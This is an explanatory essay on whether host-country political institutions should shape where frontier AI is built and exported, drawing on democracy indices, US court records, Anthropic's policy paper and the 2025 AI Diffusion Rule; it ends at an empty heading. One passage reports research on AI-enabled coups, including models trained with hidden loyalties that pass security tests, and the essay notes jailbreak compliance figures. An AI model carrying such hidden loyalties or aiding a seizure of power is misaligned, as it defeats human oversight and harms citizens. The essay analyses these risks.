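# Host-Country Political Institutions and Decisions on Where Frontier AI Is Built and Who May Use It

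## How a host government gains power over AI, and what limits it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, and each company is subject to the laws of the countries where it is registered or has staff, data centres or stored models. Each of these countries is a host country. Countries differ greatly in how far courts and legislatures can restrain the people who run the government, and people in AI policy disagree about whether that difference should count in decisions about AI. The best-known answer is that democracies should build the most capable systems first. In 2026 the same question came up about the United States itself.

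The question covers three decisions, and an answer that suits one may not suit the others. One is where developers train and run their systems. A large data centre costs billions of dollars and cannot be moved, so whoever picks the site is betting on how the country will be governed in ten or twenty years, after several elections or a change of ruler.

A host government's power over who may use a system depends heavily on how the developer supplies it. With API access, customers use the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer can end API access within minutes, and in June 2026 a US government order had the effect of ending foreign users' access to two Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic. But once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, they cannot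 be recalled.

Officials also design export and access controls, the general rules for what may leave a country and who may receive it. A company can look closely at each customer, but officials writing a rule for the whole world need a test they can apply to whole countries, which makes scores for political institutions tempting.

The United States and China are, for now, the leading hosts. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal put the US share of global GPU cluster performance (roughly, the computing power of linked AI chips) at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. These shares are rough guides, since they are more than a year old and the industry builds quickly. He counted forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which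 he names as the largest engines of AI innovation, all have their headquarters in California. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea want a share of the chips, data centres, energy or talent, partly to depend less on the United States and China. Segal is unsure they can get it, because these middle powers may never catch up if models keep requiring huge amounts of energy and capital.

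### The points at which a government can act

Most of a host government's power over AI comes from ordinary laws that long predate AI. Under these laws, the government can seize an asset, force a shutdown, compel changes to a model or its terms of use, or cut off some users but not others.

A host government's first source of power over an AI company is company law and contracts, because they reach the people who run it. The country where a company is registered can prosecute its directors, and its legislature can nationalise the firm. Short of that, the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. A government that buys AI can also press for changes through its contracts and punish a company that refuses. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons,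 Segal writes, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger military systems, which shuts it out of defence work. Governments usually use such pressure to compel changes, and seizing the whole firm is the most extreme case.

A government can control a developer's staff more easily than its software, because it can refuse visas, withdraw security clearances, forbid travel abroad or bring charges. The United States has considerable leverage of this kind because, according to Segal, it attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier. These measures slow a developer down or push its managers to comply, but they do not give the government a working model. If the government seizes a system, however, keeping the staff in the country can help it keep that system running and improving, which would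 otherwise be difficult.

Control over chips and electricity is blunter. Officials can hold a shipment at customs, refuse a grid connection or send police to a data center, and cutting the power stops everything that runs there. Governments have often seized industrial plants. In April 1952, for example, President Harry Truman took over most of the US steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

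Stored weights could not be recovered in the same way. They fit on a few hard drives, and a government can get a copy through a search warrant, a secret order or a guard with a key. If a ministry has held a model's weights for eight weeks, an order to return them may achieve very little, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Courts can therefore protect weights mainly by acting before they are copied. It is also hard to host chips abroad while keeping the model at home, because chips need a model's weights in memory to run it.

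Developers often rent computing from cloud companies, so a government with authority over the cloud company may be able to act without the developer's cooperation. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid legal demand must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. Governments can also order a provider to suspend an account or drop customers from a named country, which lets them shut down services or restrict who can use them well outside their own territory.

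Blocking payments works more slowly. Once the US Treasury puts a firm on its main sanctions list, American banks must block the firm's payments, and foreign banks that need dollars usually do the same. A sanctioned developer cannot bill its customers or pay for electricity. If the Treasury sanctions customers instead, the result is again selective access.

How much power a government gains over AI by hosting it depends on the country. Segal emphasises the power of the firms. He compares more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025, and he thinks companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre can switch it off, but if it seizes the centre, it may lack the people to make use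 of it. This limit seems much weaker for the United States or China, which can also reach the developers' staff, owners and bank accounts. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command in China, but he regards the American case as unsettled.

### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Such rules usually combine a list of items with a list of destinations, and add restrictions on particular buyers and on uses such as weapons. Officials can grant an exporter's application, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep the chips at one site and admit inspectors. Exporting without a required licence is an offence.

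US export controls apply to more than goods shipped from the United States. They cover many chips made abroad with American technology or software. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for named exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without first issuing a general rule. API access fits these rules awkwardly, because the user receives the model's answers without the weights leaving the server.

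The executive branch holds most of this power. Congress passed the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018, but officials decide what goes on the export control lists. The act exempts their decisions from most of the usual procedure for suing a federal agency, so courts may supervise this power only lightly even in a country with independent judges.

### Constraint, enforcement and backsliding

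Executive constraint is the extent to which courts, legislatures and laws limit what a head of government can do. For example, a prime minister may be unable to spend money on a new motorway until parliament approves the spending. If she spends the money anyway, she commits executive overreach, which is action by a head of government or a ministry beyond the powers the law gives them.

Judicial enforcement is the ability of courts to get their rulings obeyed, including by the government. If a court orders the tax office to refund a shopkeeper, and the office neither appeals nor pays and suffers no penalty, the country's judicial enforcement is weak, even if its judges are honest.

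Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by an elected government. A typical step is a law that lowers the retirement age for judges, which forces out much of the senior bench and lets the governing party pick the replacements. Because every vote may be lawful, backsliding is hard to date and hard to define in a contract or export rule meant to respond to it.

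The limit on a host government's power that matters most depends on who is affected. A developer wants a court that can stop a seizure quickly. Foreign customers cannot vote in the host country and usually have a weak position in its courts, so a government can be well constrained in how it treats its own citizens and still be fairly free to cut foreigners off.

### How researchers score governments

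Two annual projects score political institutions in most of the world's countries, using different methods. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts, who rate over 600 attributes of political systems. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) centres on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. The Liberal Component Index covers checks on the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law, and the independence of the legislature and the courts. This second part is more relevant to whether anyone can stop a ministry from seizing a model.

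The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), published by the World Justice Project, an independent organisation based in the United States, draws on surveys of more than 215,000 members of the public as well as over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars. It covers 143 countries and jurisdictions. Its eight factors are limits on government powers, corruption, government openness, basic rights, public safety, regulatory enforcement, civil justice and criminal justice. Some of the 44 sub-factors would directly concern a data-centre owner, such as whether the government expropriates property without lawful process and adequate compensation.

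The V-Dem scores in the table are for 2025. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation, V-Dem's measure of its own uncertainty. The rule-of-law scores come from the 2025 edition of the World Justice Project's index, with the newer American figure in brackets.

| Country | V-Dem: Liberal Democracy Index | V-Dem: Liberal Component Index | World Justice Project: rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|
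| France | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Canada | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.78 |
| United States | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.68 (2026: 0.67) |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | not covered |
| China | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.48 |

The United Arab Emirates scores close to China on V-Dem's main index but within 0.04 of the United States on the World Justice Project's rule-of-law index. Hong Kong is odder still, with 0.14 from V-Dem and 0.72 from the World Justice Project, level with France. This is probably because only one of the World Justice Project's eight factors is specifically about constraints on government, and a state with little crime, little bribery and efficient regulators can do well on several of the others. The overall rule-of-law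 score is therefore useful to an investor worried about a corrupt permit office, but V-Dem's second column or the World Justice Project's single factor for constraints on government powers is more relevant to someone worried about what a ruler might do with a seized model.

The two projects also disagree about how far the United States has fallen. The V-Dem Institute reports that the country's score on its Liberal Democracy Index fell 24 percent in a single year. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, and they find that legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 while elections held steady. The World Justice Project recorded a 2.8 percent fall in the country's score in its 2025 edition. La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026) reports that in the October 2026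 edition the score fell another 1.8 percent and the country dropped three places to 30th of 143. Its civil justice rank fell to 47th, from 37th in the World Justice Project (2025) country summary.

There is little doubt that American democracy has weakened, but the size of the decline is less certain. Pew Research Center compared V-Dem with two other ratings, and all three showed a weakening over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. V-Dem's experts judge the top of the state, where the change happened. *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), a legal commentary on the V-Dem findings published by Verfassungsblog, attributes severely weakened checks and balances to "executive aggrandizement". A household survey about police, courts and permits will show such a change later and less clearly. V-Dem's figure is therefore probably more relevant here, though it is also more affected by the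 mood of a few thousand academics.

That is the main criticism of expert ratings, and V-Dem has taken it up in a 2025 working paper on pessimism and the assessment of backsliding, which Nord and colleagues list. Surveys of the public have a different weakness. In *Rule of Law Is Alive and Well Outside the United States*, an undated and polemical opinion piece about an earlier edition of the World Justice Project's index, Swanson objects that countries with better propaganda score better, since people who believe they live under the rule of law will report that they do. The objection has some force for any state that controls its press, though the index also draws on lawyers and scholars.

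A more practical problem is that V-Dem's scores lag behind events. The scores for 2025 appeared in March 2026, so they don't reflect anything that governments did to AI companies in the months that followed. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a country's score for a past year can change after someone has relied on it. An export rule with a cut-off at, say, 0.60 would have to account for these revisions and for the margins of error. The gap of 0.06 between France and Canada, for example, is about one standard deviation, which is too small to rank the two with any confidence.

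High scores can also fall. Nord and colleagues count the United Kingdom among ten countries newly identified as moving towards autocracy, and LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that Britain fell in the latest rule-of-law index too. China ranked 92nd, the same place as a year before, according to The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026). The World Justice Project announced that judicial limits on government weakened in 63 percent of countries, in a release quoted in The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026). A commentator in V-Dem's own report warns readers against extrapolating from present trends, but anyone choosing where to build a data centre meant to last twenty years has to extrapolate to some extent.

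### The argument in premises

The argument for weighing a host country's political institutions depends on roughly the premises below. It does not settle how much weight they should get. People on different sides of the debate tend to reject different premises.

1. Control of frontier AI will bring great military, economic or policing power. Those who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, dispute this. Segal leaves it open, and writes that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, "is not a given".
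2. A host government can take or direct that control even when the developer objects. People who think the large AI companies are becoming powers in their own right have doubts about this, as do companies that build abroad and expect to keep technical control of their equipment.
3. A government under weak executive constraint is more likely to misuse the power, at home or abroad. Defenders of the Gulf monarchies as hosts reply that a ruler's interests and alliances predict his conduct better than his courts do.
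4. Constraint differs between countries, outsiders can measure it, and it lasts long enough to plan around. Critics of the indices dispute the measuring. Those most worried about the United States dispute the lasting, and can cite a 24 percent fall in one year.
5. Constraint that works for motorways and tax refunds will also work for frontier AI, under secrecy and claims of national security. Supporters of putting AI projects under several countries at once doubt this of any single state, however well it scores.
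6. Choosing sites, users and export rules by this standard changes who ends up with the power, at an acceptable cost. Many exporters disagree, on the ground that a refused buyer will turn to a Chinese supplier.
7. So a host country's institutions should count in all three decisions. Someone who accepts the premises for siting can still reject them for access, where a developer that keeps the weights can correct a mistake later.

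## Should democracies build the most capable AI first?

The argument that democracies should build the most capable AI first is mostly about China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes the argument in detail through two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese labs trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

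### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic claims that the political system in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for building and using it, and it wants democratically elected governments to have that responsibility. It says little about how the leading country's rules would spread to other countries, but it is more concrete about the benefits of having a model first. In April 2026, it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before any American lab had an equivalent. Anthropic also thinks that a government can deploy a new military capability within weeks. The country that has the model first gains these advantages even if no other country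 copies its laws.

The paper also describes how AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed people to read letters, watch public squares and make arrests, and those people can get tired, take bribes or refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do most of the work, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This argument seems the strongest part of the case, because it explains why the kind of government a country has should matter more for AI than for other valuable technologies.

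It is less clear that democracies can get so far ahead. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more, and says only that it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It bases its optimism on chips, citing an analysis in which the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei have 4 percent of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

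Chinese labs have so few chips that they should be much further behind American labs than they are. Anthropic attributes this to their smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement could quickly widen the American lead if evasion explains most of Chinese labs' unexpected progress, but it will achieve less if their engineers have also learned to get more out of each chip. Anthropic answers that finding such efficiencies takes a lot of computing power. That is plausible, but the size of the resulting lead remains uncertain.

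The paper therefore mainly recommends tighter chip controls. Anthropic wants the government to spend more on enforcement, stop Chinese labs from using controlled chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use of chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out. Anthropic also asks for action against distillation and for help with exporting American AI. These measures would hurt some of the company's competitors, which is a good reason to check its figures but doesn't make its argument wrong.

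None of the recommendations would place a new limit on the US government. Anthropic lists political stability as one of four fronts of the competition but explicitly leaves it aside. Tighter export controls would also give the US executive branch more discretion.

### The objection from American institutions

Anthropic writes that it worries about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" with frontier AI, so its principle could one day apply to the United States. Some critics think it already does, because a country whose executive ignores its courts no longer earns the preference given to democracies. If they are right, an engineer who helps American labs get ahead is strengthening the kind of government she wanted to keep away from AI. Critics made this objection after President Donald Trump signed an order in February 2025 that some of them read as making him the sole interpreter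 of the law.

Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on executive-branch employees in their official work. It does not bind judges, members of Congress or private companies, so a court can still rule that the president has misread a statute. Its first section lists an independent judiciary among the safeguards of accountable government.

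But the order does weaken a check inside the government. An official who thinks a planned rule goes beyond the statute may not present that view as the position of the United States, in a regulation or in court, without permission from the president or the attorney general. The order also requires independent regulatory agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. AI companies can now rely less on sceptical government lawyers to stop an unlawful order before the government issues it, so they depend more on judges.

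### What American judges have been able to enforce

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. A judge who finds a policy unlawful may now be able to protect only the people in the case. The vote was 6 to 3, Lawfare reported, and the justices left open whether the policy in dispute, an end to birthright citizenship for some groups, was constitutional.

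*Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction*, a commentary from Stanford Law School, notes that plaintiffs can still ask a court to set aside an agency's rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for suing federal agencies. The justices also left courts able to protect a whole class of people in one suit. These routes may help less in a dispute over AI exports, because Congress exempted export controls from most of that act. A developer could win an order that protects only itself, leaving its competitors and their customers cut off.

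Trump's emergency tariffs were a harder test for the court because they were central to his economic policy. The American Society of International Law lists tariffs of up to 25 percent on Canada and Mexico, up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10 percent on all trading partners. Trump had imposed them under a 1977 law on national emergencies. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the justices ruled 6 to 3 that this law does not authorise tariffs. The majority included two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett (TechNews, *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*).

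Trump obeyed the ruling. He ordered agencies to stop collecting the tariffs as soon as practicable, the law firm Blank Rome reports, though he kept the declared emergencies and the tariffs he had imposed under other laws. His compliance is the best evidence against the claim that American courts no longer bind the president. But the ruling came about a year after he began imposing the tariffs, and one that slow would be little use to a developer whose model weights the government had seized.

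The government's record in the lower courts is much worse. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, describes an Associated Press review of the first 15 months of Trump's second term. District judges found that the administration was violating their orders in at least 31 lawsuits over issues such as mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. That is about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the government. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the four-year terms of other recent administrations. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31.

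The administration's defenders point to the appeals. In 15 of the 31 suits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or did both. A White House spokeswoman said that higher courts had overturned unlawful rulings and that the administration would keep complying with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". This is a fair point about some of the rulings but a weak defence of the violations, because a party must normally obey an order until a higher court suspends it. A promise to obey "lawful" rulings also leaves officials room to decide which rulings are lawful.

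Most of the known violations are in immigration detention. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, collected cases in which people challenged their detention and the government broke a judge's order. Almost two-thirds came from Minnesota, the site of a large enforcement operation. Some violations were trivial, such as a status report filed a day late. In 110 cases the government did not release someone on time, and in eight it deported people despite a judge's order to keep them in the country. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025, since updated) records at least 740 such detention cases by June 2026, and 34 cases of other kinds.

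Judges got officials to comply in almost all of the 300 cases that Pompilio and Wittes studied, usually by issuing further orders or threatening to hold them in contempt, a finding of disobedience that can lead to fines or jail. But judges rarely punished anyone, and in most cases nobody identified the officials responsible.

It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* quotes Jason Pulliam, a Texas judge Trump appointed in 2019, describing violations at "a nearly unimaginable level". But Pulliam accepted that officials had not meant to defy him when they deported a man to Honduras against his order, and he did not hold them in contempt. The number of immigration detainees petitioning for release rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 a year later, so overload must explain part of the problem.

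Other judges have been less forgiving. Judge Stephanie Gallagher held the administration in contempt after it deported a young Salvadoran man for a second time, in breach of three of her orders, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt of Court Again for Wrongful Deportation*. In October 2026 a Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt, according to Boyle's *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case* (2026). Immigration authorities had rearrested a man a court had freed, then repeatedly failed to give the judge information about the arrest.

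Judges have also become less willing to take the government's word. They normally presume that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they give, but Just Security quotes several who say that this administration has lost that presumption. This could help a company that wants a court to examine whether a national security claim is genuine.

This record supports only a weaker version of the objection. American courts can still stop a major policy, and officials usually obey them in the end, but enforcement of court rulings has become slow and uneven. It has worked worst for foreigners in custody, who have the least power to insist on it. Importers who fought the tariffs won a ruling that the president carried out. Foreign users of an American AI service would probably fare better than the detainees but worse than the importers.

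### Whether the present government is the right test

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI judge the American state over decades rather than by its current president. Voters can replace the president every four years, and the constitution and courts outlast any one administration. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum discussion about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), one commenter with a similar view expects the United States to get a couple of chances to change direction before anyone determines the long-term future, and doubts that China will get any.

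Whether this reply works depends on when the decisive systems arrive. It is reasonable for someone choosing a site for a data centre that will run into the 2040s, but it fits badly with Anthropic's own dates. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the present government will be the first to have power over it, and the country's longer record will matter mainly for how well its courts and Congress hold up until then.

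The comparison with China is easier to defend. China has no competitive national elections, and V-Dem still scores it far below the United States. Participants in the forum discussion bring up Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and argue that censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions in Chinese labs, as it did with the origins of COVID-19. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

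These are good reasons to rank the United States above China, but they don't establish how much danger is worth accepting to keep it ahead. One participant in the discussion points out that the realistic choice is usually between China getting there 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting there 3 to 6 months after, rather than between AI in America and AI in China. The value of a policy that gains a few more months therefore depends entirely on how the leading country uses them.

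Some people also argue that China would be safer in one respect. The Communist Party does not tolerate rivals, and an AI system that escaped human control would be one. The party has officials inside the companies and could order a halt quickly, while an American government might hesitate to interfere with private firms until the public demanded it.

But the party would first have to find out that a model is dangerous. A local official who reports one may annoy superiors who want to catch up with the United States, and an engineer who warns the public may go to prison, whereas an American engineer can go to a newspaper. The argument also applies only to AI that nobody controls. If AI does what its owners want, a party determined to keep power is what Anthropic is worried about.

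Many of those who fear such a loss of control think that racing is a bigger danger than either government. A company with a rival close behind has a reason to cut testing short, and its government has a reason to delay safety rules. Anthropic agrees, and concludes that the United States needs a lead large enough to relieve the pressure. Critics answer that a lead only helps if the leader uses it to be careful, and that talk of beating China encourages American labs to go faster. Chip controls are somewhat different because they slow one side without requiring the other to speed up. Whether they reduce the danger overall depends on how American companies use the extra time, which nobody can guarantee.

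### Coups that need very few people

Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to democracies too. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the state running, and constitutions hold partly because enough of these people would refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

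They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that pass the army's security tests and later act on the company's behalf. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable model to themselves and use its help with weapons, hacking and strategy until nobody could stop them.

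Courts also depend on human cooperation. American judges have no force of their own, and the marshals who carry out their orders work for the Justice Department. In the detention cases, judges got officials to comply largely by threatening them with contempt, which works because people fear fines and jail. An AI system that managed detention would have no such fear, and there might be few officials left to threaten. A country with a good record of executive constraint could therefore lose that constraint soon after its government automates.

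Today's institutions would still matter under this argument, because they affect whether anyone adopts safeguards beforehand. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their models for hidden loyalties and share access with several independent parties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A legislature that can defy the executive is much more likely to insist on such rules, but it has to act before the executive can govern without it.

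A very long lead looks less attractive when the threat comes from inside the leading country. In Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, the few labs at the frontier are all in the United States. If an American president or company then used AI to seize power, no other country would have comparable systems to resist with.

### An example with invented numbers

It is easier to see how these arguments trade off with some numbers, all of them invented. Suppose that either country A or country B will build the decisive AI system, and that p is the chance that its executive is unconstrained when the system arrives. Count the harm as 1 if the executive is unconstrained and as 0.1 if it is constrained, since constrained governments also do damage. The expected harm is then:

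p + 0.1(1 − p)

If p is 0.25 for A and 0.95 for B, the expected harms are 0.325 and 0.955, so A is the better host by 0.63. If backsliding then raises A's p to 0.60, A's expected harm rises to 0.64. A is still the better host, but the benefit of putting it first falls by half, to 0.315.

Putting A first may require a race, which may itself do harm. If A is certain to come first with the race and B is certain to come first without it, the race reverses the ranking only if the harm it adds exceeds 0.63 in the first case or 0.315 in the second. Both thresholds are high, so someone can lose a good deal of faith in American courts and still want American labs ahead.

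Real policies, however, only change the odds of who is first. If a policy raises A's chance by 20 percentage points, its benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it decided the outcome. The risk of a coup lowers the benefit further, because a constrained government may not stay constrained. One way to account for this is to raise the harm assigned to a constrained government from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Assumptions | Added harm that cancels the benefit, A's p = 0.25 | Added harm that cancels the benefit, A's p = 0.60 |
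|---|---|---|
| Policy decides who is first; constrained government counts as 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.315 |
| Policy raises A's chance by 20 points; constrained government counts as 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Policy raises A's chance by 20 points; constrained government counts as 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.042 |

The result also depends on how bad it would be to lose control of AI altogether. Someone who thinks this would be ten times as bad as an unconstrained executive would count it as 10. If racing makes this outcome just one percentage point more likely, it adds a little under 0.1 to the expected harm. On the second row's assumptions, racing would still be worthwhile when A's p is 0.25 but not when it is 0.60. People who agree with Anthropic that a large lead would make developers more careful would expect the policy to reduce this risk and would favour it in every row.

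## The 2025 US chip rule that sorted countries into three tiers

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule sorted every country into one of three tiers by how freely it could buy advanced American AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally revoked it in November 2026. It is still useful evidence because officials had to state what made a country safe enough to host frontier AI, and their criteria did not mention elections or courts.

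The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), under the Export Control Reform Act. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations.

The favoured group was the United States and eighteen others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they had promised not to pass them on. Officials would normally refuse licence applications for Macau and some two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, fell in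 between. Lawyers called the groups tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and the name came into common use.

A buyer's treatment under the rule depended on its owner as well as its location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris, for example, could not use the exception for France.

### How many chips a middle-tier country could receive

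The bureau counted chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Every middle-tier country, including India and Iceland, had the same cap of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. Washington could raise the cap by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave satisfactory security assurances.

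TechCrunch has worked out that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That makes each chip worth about 16,000 TPP, so a middle-tier country could receive:

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,000 chips

A newer chip with twice the performance would halve that number. The same conversion gives the other limits in the rule.

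| Limit for middle-tier destinations | TPP | H100 or H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One customer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,000 |
| One country with full security assurances | 1,580 million | about 99,000 |
| One approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | about 317,000 |

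The last two rows show how a country could receive more chips than its cap allowed. A data-centre company based anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply to become a "national validated end user". If it met strict security standards, it received its own allowance in each country where it won approval, and its chips did not count against that country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these allowances about 12 months behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

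Companies from the favoured countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in favoured countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

These limits would have favoured the large American cloud companies. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Portugal, well above Portugal's own cap. Portugal would then have had plenty of chips on its soil, but they would have belonged to an American company that Washington could have pressured.

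### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It also exempted unpublished models less capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal them. The bureau claimed authority over weights that foreigners produced with American chips, so a developer could not escape the control by training abroad.

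Officials would normally refuse to license model weights for companies based outside the favoured group. A company from a favoured country could store weights almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if the building was secure enough. This is a weak safeguard against the host government, which can send police to a secure building. The bureau was worried about theft and smuggling, and it tried to prevent both mainly by choosing which companies to approve.

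The rule added no restrictions on API access, so a customer in Warsaw or Riyadh could still use the best American models. The US government left API access alone until its order of June 2026.

### How officials chose the countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the favoured group. A government had to have measures against the diversion of technology to other countries. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The bureau did not explain its decision on any particular country.

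All eighteen favoured partners are democracies, but the rule left many other democracies out of that tier. Switzerland and Estonia, which usually rank near the top of V-Dem's index, had the same default cap as Saudi Arabia, which ranks near the bottom, and Vietnam, a one-party state. Knowing how well a country's courts restrain its executive would not have been enough to predict its tier.

Alliances don't explain the list much better. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier, including Poland and Portugal, while Ireland and Taiwan were in the favoured group despite having no defence treaty with the United States. Cooperation on export controls doesn't explain it either, since Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier despite being on the Commerce Department's list of close export-control partners. That leaves the vague "ecosystem" criterion, which probably let officials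 favour countries with large technology industries or a role in making chips.

A foreign government's conduct did matter for placement in the bottom tier. The United States embargoes arms to some countries partly because of repression or civil war, and the rule used the arms embargo list to define its bottom tier. The bureau also named mass surveillance among the dangers of AI. For weaker chips bound for embargoed countries, it told reviewers to check whether a buyer's military or intelligence ties raised human rights concerns, but it set no such test for advanced chips going to a middle-tier government.

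### Export rules that judge a government's conduct

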